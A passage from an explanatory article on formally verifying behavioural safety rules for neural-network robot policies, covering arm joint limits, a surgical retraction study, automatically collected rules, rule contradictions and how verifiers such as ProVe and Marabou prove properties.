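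A single box for first-joint angles from 0° to 20° would have to cover second-joint angles from 21.7° to 50.2°. A rule over this box would forbid the step at the pose (20°, 50°), which is harmless because the tip is 12 centimetres from the wall and the step moves it only about 1 centimetre. The box also includes the pose (0°, 30°), where the tip would already be past the wall. A verifier could return this pose as a counterexample, although the arm can never be in it.

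Thinner boxes fit better. For first-joint angles from 0° to 1°, the box only needs to run from 47.2° to 50.2°, which is one degree more than the band itself. About 83 boxes of this width are needed to follow the edge for this one action. On an arm with six joints, the dangerous range of one joint can depend on the angles of the other five. Even if an engineer divides each of those five ranges into coarse slices of 10°, there are 24⁵ combinations, or about 8 million. The engineer can leave out the many combinations that are nowhere near an obstacle, but has to start again if the obstacle moves.

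Corsi and colleagues' general definition also allows preconditions bounded by linear inequalities in several inputs, so their sides can slope. For the two-link arm, sloping strips follow the edge with far fewer pieces than upright boxes. But the true edge is curved, so the engineer still has to choose between many small pieces and a few larger ones that include safe poses.

### Giving the policy distances instead

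Another approach is to give the policy distances to obstacles as extra inputs, like those a laser scanner gives a mobile robot. An engineer could then write a rule for any arm pose in which the clearance is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how far one step can move the arm. When the two-link arm is straight, a 2-degree turn of the first joint moves the tip by 2.4 centimetres, while the same turn of the second joint moves it by 1 centimetre. A threshold that works for every action has to allow for the larger movement.

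The tip's distance from the wall does not by itself determine which action to forbid. When the first joint is at 0°, the tip is about 3 millimetres from the wall with the second joint's angle, θ₂, at either 49° or −49°. The arm must not reduce θ₂ at 49° or increase it at −49°. A laser beam avoids this ambiguity because it points in a fixed direction from the robot's body.

An engineer could instead supply, as an input, the clearance that the arm would have after each possible action. The rule would then be easy to write as a box: the network must never choose action k if the clearance after k is negative. But a program that can compute these clearances could also block the action directly, without any proof about the network. The verifier also treats all the inputs in a box as independent, although the joint angles and the obstacle's position determine the clearances, so it can report counterexamples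 that no real pose produces.

### Tissue retraction with a surgical arm

Some limits do become boxes if the policy controls the tip's position directly and leaves the joint movements to a conventional controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in a simulated kidney operation. An arm of the da Vinci surgical robot has to reach the layer of fat covering the kidney, grasp it near a tumour and lift it to expose the tumour.

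The policy's eight inputs are the state of the gripper, the three coordinates of the tip, the three coordinates of its current goal, and the distance between the tip and the goal. Along each axis, the policy can move the tip 0.5 millimetres in either direction or leave it where it is. Because the tip's coordinates are inputs, a limit on its left-right position can be written as an interval on one input, which was impossible with joint angles.

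Pore and colleagues defined a safe workspace that keeps the tip away from hard structures such as the ribs and the spine. They ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour. Six rules set limits for the lifting phase, but only five for the approach, because there is nothing to hit in one of the six directions.

They trained one policy with a penalty of 1 for leaving the workspace or touching an organ with the arm, and another without the penalty. Both learned the task in about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps each. The verifier then computed the violation rate for each rule:

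| Limit | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (towards the spine) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Lifting, lower x | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Lifting, upper x | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Lifting, lower y | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Each of the other four | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 3.07% | 27.02% |

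The penalty had almost no effect on the arm's performance. Over a grid of 25 starting positions, the visible share of the tumour averaged 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it.

The figures for the approach do not support Pore and colleagues' claim that their method provides a safety guarantee. The policy trained with the penalty still broke the rule for the side facing the spine on almost a quarter of the precondition's volume. In 1,000 simulated runs, it rarely reached states that lead to a violation, which is useful evidence about normal operation but not a guarantee. Pore and colleagues also suggest giving the rules different weights, because some matter more than others.

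Three other policies received penalties for only some of the rules. The one trained on the first three rules had a violation rate of 0.0% on all three, but 100% on the upper z limit during the approach, compared with 29.8% for the policy trained without any penalty. Pore and colleagues suspect that avoiding one limit can push the arm towards another, but they call for more research. They also write that these policies never broke the rules they were trained on, although the paper's table lists violation rates of 14.3% and 1.6% for two such rules.

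The eleven rules cover only the instrument's tip. The shaft can touch an organ while the tip is within its limits, and although the penalty discourages this during training, no rule checks for it afterwards. The method also takes organ positions from images made before the operation. Pore and colleagues tested it only in simulation and planned to move on to artificial tissue and a real robot.

### Recent work on obstacles and people

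Little work from 2025 or 2026 appears to verify trained arm policies in this way, and even less seems to cover obstacles or people near the arm. One likely reason is that these policies take many inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that many earlier verification methods either depend on a particular system structure or scale poorly to neural systems with many dimensions. Manganaris and colleagues argue more generally that the growing complexity that has made learned policies capable also makes it harder to establish confidence in them.

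A policy that accounts for a person needs inputs that describe where the person is. Three coordinates for each of ten body parts would add 30 inputs to the Panda's nine. If a verifier cuts every input range in half once, it gets 512 boxes with nine inputs and about 550 billion with 39.

Other work on arms near people leaves the network itself unverified and uses a separate program to check each planned movement. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) compute which regions the arm and the person could reach in the near future. Their system ensures that the arm stops completely before the person is within its range. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to other robots and cites ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, as its basis for treating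 a fully stopped robot as safe.

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the condition that such a program checks covers every combination of a time interval, a robot link and a human body part. In the strictest version, no link may touch any body part during any interval. With seven links, ten body parts and twenty intervals, that makes 1,400 checks, all of which must succeed.

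Each check is simple because the program encloses the regions that the links and body parts can reach in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules do not touch if the distance between their centre lines is greater than the sum of their radii. The program calculates the link positions only for the movement it is checking, so nobody has to describe the whole set of unsafe joint angles in advance.

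Thumm and Althoff tested their method in simulation with recorded human movements. It prevented collisions that would have ended training episodes early, and the policies performed better as a result. But the check doesn't show which actions the policy prefers. If a policy kept reaching towards a person, the check would stop the robot every time, and the robot might never finish its task. Checking the policy against a behavioural property could reveal this tendency before anyone switches the robot on.

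## Where do the properties come from, and how can a set of them be wrong?

Engineers write most behavioural properties by hand, and published sets for navigation usually contain three to five rules. A set that small leaves out many dangerous situations, but Corsi and colleagues argued in 2021 that a few general rules are better than attempting a complete list.

### General rules or a complete list

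In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) argue that a complete list of safety properties is hard to write by hand, mainly because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. The designer of a robot for unfamiliar buildings rarely has that knowledge. The designer would need to know whether obstacles move, what shape they have, how large the robot is and how fast it drives and turns. Marzari and colleagues think that writing the properties by hand may not be feasible at all for robots with complex dynamics, such as four-legged ones.

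Corsi and colleagues also warn that forcing a policy to obey strict requirements can make it worse at its task. Writing a rule such as "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" requires only an understanding of the task. Their evidence comes from aircraft collision avoidance, where the policy with the fewest violations of two general rules collided almost as rarely as one that obeyed fifteen specific rules.

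A complete list of properties is possible if the robot's world is simple enough. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a world, a grid called Jumping World. The robot moves one cell left, right, up or down, and four sensors report whether the neighbouring cells contain obstacles. It can collide only by moving into an occupied cell, so four rules of the form "never move towards a detected obstacle" cover every collision. In mapless navigation, the robot sees only part of its surroundings and chooses its speeds freely, so the same action can have different consequences after identical sensor readings. For that task, Corsi and colleagues use a finite set of rules from earlier work and do not try to cover every collision.

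A general rule, such as one about any obstacle on the right, has to apply to every target position and every arrangement of objects elsewhere, so its precondition is very large. In practice, policies rarely obey such a rule for every input in the precondition. A policy that fails on one input in a million then gets the same verdict, "violated", as a policy that fails on half of them. Corsi and colleagues therefore measure the share of the precondition on which a policy violates the rule.

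### Collecting rules from collisions

Hand-written rules also miss many of the situations in which robots collide. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) counted how many of their hand-written rules applied whenever a simulated robot reached an unsafe state during training. The average was below one, so some unsafe states matched no rule. They therefore added a rule automatically after each unsafe event. Each new rule forbids the action the robot had just taken, within a small box around that state.

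Marzari and colleagues developed this idea into a method called CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), which works as follows:

1. The simulator reports a collision after the robot takes an action.
2. CROP takes the inputs from just before that action and builds a box around them. An input with the value x gets the interval from x − ε to x, where ε is a small number. The new rule is never to choose that action in that box.
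3. CROP compares the new rule with stored rules against the same action. Two rules count as different if, for at least one input, one of their intervals lies in a danger band (for example, readings from 0 to 0.09) and the two intervals are more than 0.1 apart.
4. If the rules are similar, CROP merges them by taking the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits for each input. Otherwise, it stores the new rule separately.
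5. CROP draws 10,000 random inputs from each relevant rule's box and counts how often the policy chooses the forbidden action. The training algorithm subtracts this share from the reward.
6. At the start of the next episode, CROP deletes all the rules, because the collection would otherwise grow too large.

Suppose the robot twice hits something in front of it by driving forward. The rule from the first collision has a front reading of 0.03 to 0.05 and a left reading of 0.80 to 0.85. The rule from the second has 0.04 to 0.06 in front and 0.60 to 0.65 on the left. The left readings differ by more than 0.1, but neither is in the danger band, so CROP merges the rules. The new box runs from 0.03 to 0.06 in front and from 0.60 to 0.85 on the left. Its area is nearly four times the combined area of the two old boxes, so most of it covers readings the robot has not encountered. The robot in the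 experiments has 23 inputs, so a merger that doubled the width of every interval would make the new box about 8 million times as large as either old one. The extension is sensible in this example because driving forward is wrong whatever the left reading is, but CROP does not check for this.

Marzari and colleagues trained a simulated robot with 21 laser beams around the full circle and six actions, one of which is to stand still. They used one environment with fixed boxes and another with moving cylinders. They compared CROP with penalties based on five hand-written rules, with a plain penalty for collisions, and with a constrained algorithm that tries to keep collisions below a limit. Each method had ten training runs. Afterwards, they verified all the policies against five hand-written rules and tested them in a new environment:

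| Training method | Summed violation rates, moving obstacles (%) | Summed violation rates, fixed obstacles (%) | Success in new environment | Collisions in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.66 | 1.74 | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 1.83 | 1.89 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Collision penalty | 2.17 | 2.58 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Collision limit | 2.03 | 2.22 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

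CROP has the lowest totals even though the verifier's hand-written rules favour the policies trained on such rules. But its lead is only 8 or 9%, and those policies did better on the two rules about turning left and right. In the new environment, CROP's advantage over the plain collision penalty is within the spread between runs.

The 84.9 collisions are harder to interpret. The policies trained on hand-written rules had the second-lowest violation rates but by far the most collisions, and Marzari and colleagues do not explain why. Hitting an obstacle does not end the episode in this simulator, so a robot stuck against one may register a collision at every step. Whatever the cause, checking the five rules did not reveal the high collision count.

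The paper also claims up to 11,740 "fewer collisions" during training. This figure is 5.87% of 200,000 randomly drawn inputs, so it counts bad decisions on those inputs, not actual collisions.

CROP is a training method that deletes its rules after every episode, so it does not produce a list of rules that an engineer could check a finished policy against. Each rule also forbids the last action before a collision, even if that action wasn't the cause. If a moving cylinder hits a robot that is standing still, CROP generates a rule against standing still. Marchesini and colleagues note that a generated rule forbids only one action, although several may be unsafe in the same state, and they still consider hand-written rules crucial for such cases. On a simulated drone, for which rules are hard to write by hand, they used only generated rules and got a better balance of reward and safety than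 with a collision penalty or a collision limit.

Other researchers derive rules from examples of good behaviour. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates them from data, and *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) looks for behaviour that several trusted programs have in common. The second method found previously unknown faults in networks that control video streaming and internet traffic. A robotics version could use conventional motion planners as the trusted programs. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) learns a robot's task from demonstrations. It lists as a challenge that the learned specification must satisfy safety properties, which somebody still has to supply.

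### Contradictory rules

Marchesini and colleagues use three main hand-written rules, which forbid going forward, turning left or turning right when an obstacle is close in that direction. Each rule is sensible by itself, and when two apply at once, they correctly narrow the choice. But if a robot can make only these three moves and obstacles are close in all three directions, the rules forbid everything it can do, so every policy breaks a rule, however well it was trained.

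For the forward rule, the front reading lies between 0 and 0.05 and every other reading can have any value. If the other two rules have the same form, all three apply at once on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the inputs that meet each rule's precondition. The policy breaks at least one rule on each of those inputs, so its three violation rates add up to at least 0.25%. If "close" meant a reading below 0.25, the minimum would be 6.25%. An engineer who doesn't know about the overlap might spend weeks trying to train the policy to avoid these violations.

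One remedy is to restrict each rule to situations with a way out, as Amir and colleagues did by requiring free space on the other beams. One rule in the CROP paper applies only when the two outermost of five beams read at least 0.95, so the robot always has somewhere to turn. These rules don't apply in a dead end, so the engineer has to decide separately what the robot should do there. The other remedy is to give the robot an action that is safe in a dead end, such as stopping, turning on the spot or reversing, though reversing requires rear-facing sensors.

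Generated rules can also contradict one another. If a robot is stuck against an obstacle, it may register a collision whatever it does, and CROP would then generate a rule against every action.

### Impossible inputs

A box lets every reading vary independently of the others, but real readings depend on one another. Suppose three neighbouring beams, 30 degrees apart, all hit the same flat wall. Their readings must then satisfy

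1/r_left + 1/r_right = 1.73/r_middle

where 1.73 is 2 cos 30°. In the box of all possible triples, the ones that satisfy this equation form a curved surface, which has no volume. A violation rate that measures volume therefore gives no weight to exact readings of the most common object in a building.

Most of the input box's volume consists of very cluttered scenes. If two readings are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, they differ by more than 0.5 in a quarter of cases. A robot with 51 beams around the full circle has 51 pairs of neighbouring beams, so a typical input has about 13 such jumps. A scan of an empty rectangular room would have almost none. The verifier may return a counterexample in which short and long readings alternate all the way round, as if the robot stood inside a ring of 25 thin posts.

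Amir and colleagues hold that a robot without a map can encounter any possible sensor reading. This is almost true, because a thin post at the right distance can produce any single reading except one that would place an obstacle inside the robot's body. Amir and colleagues exclude those readings with a lower limit.

An engineer can exclude more inputs by adding inequalities to the precondition, for example that neighbouring readings may differ by at most 0.3. But this would also exclude door frames, table legs and the corners of walls, which robots do hit. It is less risky to keep the wide precondition and sort the counterexamples afterwards. The engineer plots each counterexample's readings as points around the robot and judges whether anyone could build the scene from ordinary objects. If so, the engineer can build it and put the robot in front of it.

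### Gaps between what the robot senses and what is there

The opposite fault is a real danger that meets no precondition. If two beams are an angle α apart, the distance between them at range d is 2d sin(α/2). For beams 30 degrees apart, this is about 0.52 metres at a range of one metre. An object narrower than the gap can stand between the beams without changing any reading. Using the same formula, one can calculate how near a chair leg 4 centimetres wide has to be before at least one beam is sure to hit it:

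| Robot | Beams | Angle between beams | Gap at 1 m | Range at which a beam is sure to hit the leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3 | 7 over a half-circle | 30° | 52 cm | 8 cm |
| TurtleBot3 | 11 over a half-circle | 18° | 31 cm | 13 cm |
| TurtleBot4 | 15 over a half-circle | 13° | 22 cm | 18 cm |
| Kairos | 51 over the full circle | 7° | 12 cm | 32 cm |

The TurtleBot3's body keeps every obstacle at least 13.5 centimetres from the scanner, so neither version of that robot can be sure of detecting the leg before touching it. Suppose the leg is 18 centimetres ahead of the seven-beam robot and 5 centimetres to the right of its centre line. The robot is wide enough to hit the leg, but the front beam passes to the left of it, and the next beam is 10 centimetres to the right of the centre line at that distance. All the readings may be long, in which case no collision rule applies and a policy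 can drive into the leg without violating any property.

More beams narrow the gaps but add inputs, which makes verification harder. The TurtleBot3's scanner sweeps the full circle, but the policies use only a few of its measurements. An engineer could instead give the policy the shortest measurement in each 30-degree sector. This would close most of the gaps with the same number of inputs, although the inputs would no longer include the obstacle's direction within the sector.

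A single scan also doesn't show whether an obstacle is moving. A parked cylinder and one rolling towards the robot produce the same reading at the same distance, so a safe rule must set its threshold for the moving one. The earlier example used a threshold of 7 centimetres for a robot that turns at 90 degrees per second. A quarter turn takes one second, in which an obstacle moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 30 centimetres, so the threshold would have to rise to about 37 centimetres. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than the sensor's one-metre range in that time, so no threshold would be large enough.

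The usual remedy is to give the policy the previous scan as well as the current one, which together show whether an obstacle is getting closer. This doubles the number of laser inputs and creates new impossible inputs, such as a pair of scans in which an obstacle jumps across the room.

### Over-caution

A robot that never moves breaks no rule against driving or turning towards obstacles. In their 2021 experiments, Corsi and colleagues found that policies early in training obeyed the rules on a surprisingly large share of inputs. They attribute this to robots that had not yet learned the task and stayed still or moved around the same spot.

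Trained policies can be safe in this empty sense too. In Jumping World, the policies reached the target in 91 to 95% of test runs and never collided. In the remaining runs, the robot looped endlessly, which Corsi and colleagues do not count as a safety violation.

The remedy is to add at least one rule that requires progress, such as going straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is in sight. A robot that stands still breaks this rule on every input that meets its precondition. But a general ban on standing still would be too strict. In one of Marchesini and colleagues' environments, moving obstacles sometimes cover the target, and the robot has to learn to wait until they leave. The precondition of a progress rule should therefore include only situations in which waiting has no benefit.

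### Checking the rules before checking a policy

An engineer can find contradictions between rules without any neural network. For each rule i, let Xᵢ be its precondition and Aᵢ the set of actions it permits. The rules are consistent if, on every input, at least one action belongs to the Aᵢ of every rule whose precondition Xᵢ holds.

If the preconditions are boxes, this is easy to compute. Two boxes overlap if, for every input, the larger of the two lower limits does not exceed the smaller of the two upper limits. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group has a region in common. The engineer therefore compares the rules in pairs (ten comparisons for five rules), collects the groups in which all pairs overlap, and checks each group for an action that all its rules permit.

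The five published rules for the Kairos robot, Θ₀ to Θ₄, make a good test. The table covers the three directions that the rules mention:

| Obstacles near | Rules that apply | Actions that all of them permit |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | any |
| Left | Θ₀ | straight, right |
| Right | Θ₁ | straight, left |
| Front | none | **any** |
| Left and front | Θ₀, Θ₂ | right |
| Right and front | Θ₁, Θ₃ | left |
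| Left and right | Θ₀, Θ₁, Θ₄ | straight |
| Left, right and front | all five | **none** |

The last row is a contradiction, since Θ₂ permits only a right turn, Θ₃ only a left turn and Θ₄ only going straight. The contradiction would hardly affect a violation rate, even though a robot meets this situation at the end of every narrow corridor. If ten readings have to be below 0.25 for an obstacle to count as near on the right, only about a millionth of the input region covered by the precondition of Θ₂ also has an obstacle there.

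The table also shows a gap that is easy to miss in the rules. If the only obstacle is directly in front, no rule applies, so a policy can satisfy every rule and still drive into the obstacle.

The twelve joint-limit rules for the Panda arm pass the check. A joint cannot be at both of its limits at once, so at most six rules apply in any pose. Each rule forbids one of the twelve actions, so at least six actions remain allowed.

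When rules limit speeds, the engineer has to check that they allow at least one available speed for every sensor reading. The speed rules in the 2024 shielding paper by Corsi and colleagues allow none at readings below 0.17, unless the robot can reverse.

A set can pass this test on every input and still lead the robot to a position where no action is permitted. In a narrow corridor with a dead end, for example, the Kairos rules require the robot to go straight until it reaches the end, where they forbid every action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing property realizability, which means that a safe action always exists. They note that a general-purpose solver can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, but cannot guarantee that a safe one will always exist.

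*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a robot that has obeyed the rules so far can always continue to obey them. The condition is that every permitted choice leads only to situations that also have a permitted choice, however the environment behaves. Checking this requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

Simple tests can reveal the other faults. The engineer can check a dummy policy that always stands still, and if it passes, the set needs a progress rule. Placing a chair leg at many positions in a simulator shows where no rule's precondition is met. Scans recorded in real buildings show how often each rule applies, and a rule that never applies probably describes inputs the robot will not meet. The engineer can also use a trusted conventional controller to drive the robot through the same buildings. If the controller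 repeatedly breaks a rule without bringing the robot near an obstacle, the rule is probably wrong.

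## How does a verifier decide whether a property holds?

A verifier receives a trained network, a precondition and a postcondition. It must determine, with a finite amount of computation, whether the postcondition holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the precondition. Marzari and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. Some compute bounds on the network's outputs over all those inputs, then check whether the bounds guarantee the property. Others write the network and the negation of the property as a set of equations and inequalities and search for a solution, which would be a counterexample. The leading tools combine both approaches.

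### Limits on every neuron

Bound propagation starts from the interval of each input and works out an interval for every neuron, one layer at a time. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. If input i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the sum lies between these two values:

lower = b + Σᵢ [max(wᵢ, 0) · lᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) · uᵢ]

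upper = b + Σᵢ [max(wᵢ, 0) · uᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0) · lᵢ]

With a positive weight, the lower limit of the input contributes to the lower limit of the sum. A negative weight swaps the limits, because a larger input then makes the sum smaller. ReLU replaces a negative limit with zero. Corsi and colleagues note that the method works for any monotone activation function, meaning one that never switches between rising and falling.

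The two-input network from the first section scores "forward" as h₁ = max(0, a + r − 0.5) and "turn right" as h₂ = max(0, r − a), where a is the free distance ahead and r the free distance to the right. A verifier could check, for example, that "turn right" outscores "forward" whenever a is between 0 and 0.2 and r is between 0.3 and 1. Over these ranges, a + r − 0.5 lies between −0.2 and 0.7, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.7. Because h₂ subtracts a, its lower limit uses the largest a, giving 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and its upper limit uses the smallest, giving 1 − 0 = 1.

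Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the true scores always lie within the computed intervals. But the intervals are often too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on one another, as Landers and Doryab (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*. In a small network that Corsi and colleagues use as an illustration, the first pass gives an output between 6 and 56. Splitting one input's range in half and combining the results for the two halves narrows this to between 8 and 54.

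### Why rankings are harder than ranges

The first section showed that the exact ranges of two scores can overlap even when one action always wins. A simpler case has one input x between 0 and 1, and two scores:

y₁ = x

y₀ = x + 0.6

Action 0 wins on every input because y₀ is always 0.6 higher than y₁. But y₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and y₀ from 0.6 to 1.6, so the two intervals overlap between 0.6 and 1. A verifier that uses only these intervals cannot rule out an input where y₁ is 0.9 and y₀ is 0.7.

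Cutting the input range in half resolves the doubt:

| Input x | Range of y₁ | Range of y₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

In each half, the highest possible y₁ is below the lowest possible y₀, so action 0 wins on the whole range.

The number of boxes the verifier needs rises steeply with the number of inputs. Suppose the policy has seven inputs between 0 and 1, with y₁ equal to their sum and y₀ equal to their sum plus 0.6. The intervals for y₀ and y₁ separate only in boxes whose seven side lengths add up to less than 0.6. If the verifier always cuts boxes in half, it needs 2²⁶ of them, or about 67 million, to prove that y₀ is always greater than y₁, which is obvious from the formulas.

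### Subtracting the scores first

The alternative is to compute limits for the difference between the scores. The last layer of a network that scores actions usually has no activation function, so each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. A program can subtract the two sets of weights and the two constants and use the result as a new output. In the one-input example, both scores give x the weight 1, so the new weight is 0 and the new constant is 0.6:

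y₀ − y₁ = (1 − 1) · x + 0.6 = 0.6

One pass gives exactly 0.6, including for the seven-input policy. Computing each score's interval first and then subtracting the intervals loses the information that both scores contain the same x. The difference then ranges from −0.4 to 1.6, which is too wide to prove the property.

For a "never" rule with three actions, a verifier needs two such outputs. For "never left", these are "straight" minus "left" and "right" minus "left", and the rule holds on a box if either one is positive throughout the box. The rule can also hold when neither is, if "straight" scores higher than "left" in one part of the box and "right" scores higher than "left" in the rest. The verifier may then still need to cut the box.

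Subtraction also cannot remove looseness introduced in earlier layers. In the two-input network, the computed limits of h₂ − h₁ are 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and 1 − 0 = 1. The true minimum is 0.1, so the rule holds, but the interval contains zero and therefore cannot prove it. The interval is loose because the calculation lets the two hidden neurons vary independently, although both depend on the same a and r.

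### ProVe: cut, bound, sort, repeat

ProVe, the verifier that Corsi and colleagues published in 2021, relies on cutting. For a rule such as "never left", it works like this:

1. Cut each undecided box in half along one input.
2. Propagate intervals through the network for every new box.
3. Mark a box as proved if the highest possible score for "left" is below the lowest possible score for some other action. Mark it as violated if the lowest possible score for "left" is above the highest possible score for every other action. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
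4. Set the proved and violated boxes aside, and repeat with the undecided ones.
5. Stop when no undecided boxes remain or when the boxes have reached a smallest size, ε.

The property holds if ProVe proves it for every box. Otherwise, ProVe returns the violated boxes and their share of the precondition's volume.

On the two-input network, this procedure must cut the range of r into eight slices. At a = 0.2, "turn right" leads by only 0.1, so the intervals separate only in slices narrower than 0.1. The range of r is 0.7 wide, so four slices would each be 0.175 wide, which is too wide, but eight would each be 0.0875 wide, which is narrow enough.

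The boxes do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of them at once. ProVe stores each box as a row of a matrix, with two numbers per input, and cuts all the boxes with a single matrix multiplication. Corsi and colleagues chose the simple interval formulas partly for this reason. They argue that computing many rough bounds in parallel can be faster than computing a few careful ones, and as accurate.

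### What the smallest size does to the guarantee

Without a smallest box size, ProVe might never finish, because any box containing a point where two actions score exactly the same remains undecided, however small it becomes. The limit ε guarantees that ProVe finishes, but the number of boxes can still be enormous. The TurtleBot3 policy has twelve inputs, so even 20 steps per input give 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, combinations.

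If a box is proved, the property holds at every point inside it, including points between the sensor's steps. The guarantee is weaker for inputs that no decided box contains. Once a box has shrunk to a single value per input, its lower and upper limits coincide, and bound propagation computes the network's scores at that point. The comparison then always gives a result, but only for that point, so a policy could pass at two neighbouring steps and fail between them.

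The published formula for the cut also leaves a gap around each midpoint. With ε = 0.01, it splits an input between 0 and 1 into halves that run from 0 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 1, and ProVe never examines the values between them. The gap does not matter if the sensor cannot produce a reading inside it. For inputs that can fall in the gap, such as a target direction that another program calculates to many decimal places, the verdict "holds" does not prove the property for the whole precondition.

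An engineer who wants such a proof can let the two halves meet at the midpoint and report any box still undecided at the smallest size as "unknown". The verdict "holds" then covers every real-valued input in the precondition, and ε determines only how often the verifier returns "unknown".

### The comparison with Neurify

Corsi and colleagues tested ProVe's speed on 15 standard properties of ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. They compared it with Neurify, which computes tighter bounds for each box. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, about 22 times as long.

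| Property | Neurify (s) | ProVe (s) | Neurify ÷ ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,352 | 340 | 57 |
| 8 | 412 | 11.2 | 37 |
| 1 | 1,037 | 345 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 114 | 132 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.09 |
| All 15 | 25,527 | 1,163 | 22 |
| All except property 2 | 6,174 | 824 | 7.5 |

Property 2 alone accounts for 78% of the difference. Without it, the ratio falls to about 7.5. ProVe was slower on four properties, though on one of them by only a few hundredths of a second. Corsi and colleagues attribute its weaker results on easy properties to the time spent loading data into the GPU's memory.

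The hardware also favours ProVe. It ran on an NVIDIA 2070 graphics card, whereas Corsi and colleagues say that methods like Neurify's cannot easily run in parallel. The table therefore compares two programs on one desktop computer and does not show that simple intervals are the better method. Later tools also run the more careful calculations on graphics cards, so the main reason for preferring simple intervals is now much weaker.

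### Searching for a counterexample with a constraint solver

A constraint solver begins with the opposite of the rule. For the two-input network, it looks for values of a and r that satisfy all of the following:

0 ≤ a ≤ 0.2, 0.3 ≤ r ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ h₂

Without the ReLUs, this would be a set of linear inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A ReLU has two linear parts, one where its input is negative and the output is zero, and one where the output equals the input. The solver can therefore treat each part as a separate case. Here r − a is never negative in the box, so h₂ always equals r − a, and only h₁ needs two cases:

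- If a + r − 0.5 ≥ 0, then h₁ = a + r − 0.5. The condition h₁ ≥ h₂ becomes a ≥ 0.25, which contradicts a ≤ 0.2.
- If a + r − 0.5 ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. The condition becomes r ≤ a, which is impossible because r is at least 0.3 and a at most 0.2.

Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. If the precondition extended to a ≤ 0.3, the first case would have solutions, and the solver would return one, such as the counterexample in the first section.

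*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, a widely used solver of this kind. Marabou first uses bound propagation to compute limits for the neurons, which simplifies the problem because it often shows that a ReLU can only be in one of its two parts. It then splits the ReLU that it estimates will have the largest effect, recomputes the limits for each case and continues. Marabou can also divide the problem among several processors. For networks with up to ten inputs, such as the nine-input TurtleBot3 policies of Amir and colleagues, it does so by default by cutting the input ranges. The paper reports that Amir and colleagues used Marabou to find endless loops, a property that covers several decisions in a row.

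In Marabou, the user writes an action-ranking condition as an ordinary linear inequality between two outputs. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, adding two lines to a short program checks whether the first output can be at most half of the second.

Marabou can also produce a certificate for the verdict "holds". In the example above, the certificate would list the two cases and show the contradiction in each, such as a number having to be both at least 0.25 and at most 0.2. A much simpler program can then check the certificate, so an engineer doesn't have to trust Marabou's search. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. These certificates contain more than 1.46 million final cases in total. Marabou's checker confirmed over 99.99% of the cases, and a separate solver confirmed the rest. At the time, Marabou could not produce certificates while running in parallel.

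### Why no method is always fast

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The policies of Amir and colleagues have 32 hidden neurons, which gives up to 2³² cases (about 4.3 billion). An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

Better algorithms avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably not in every instance. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve a large class of logical puzzles for which nobody has found a fast method, despite decades of work.

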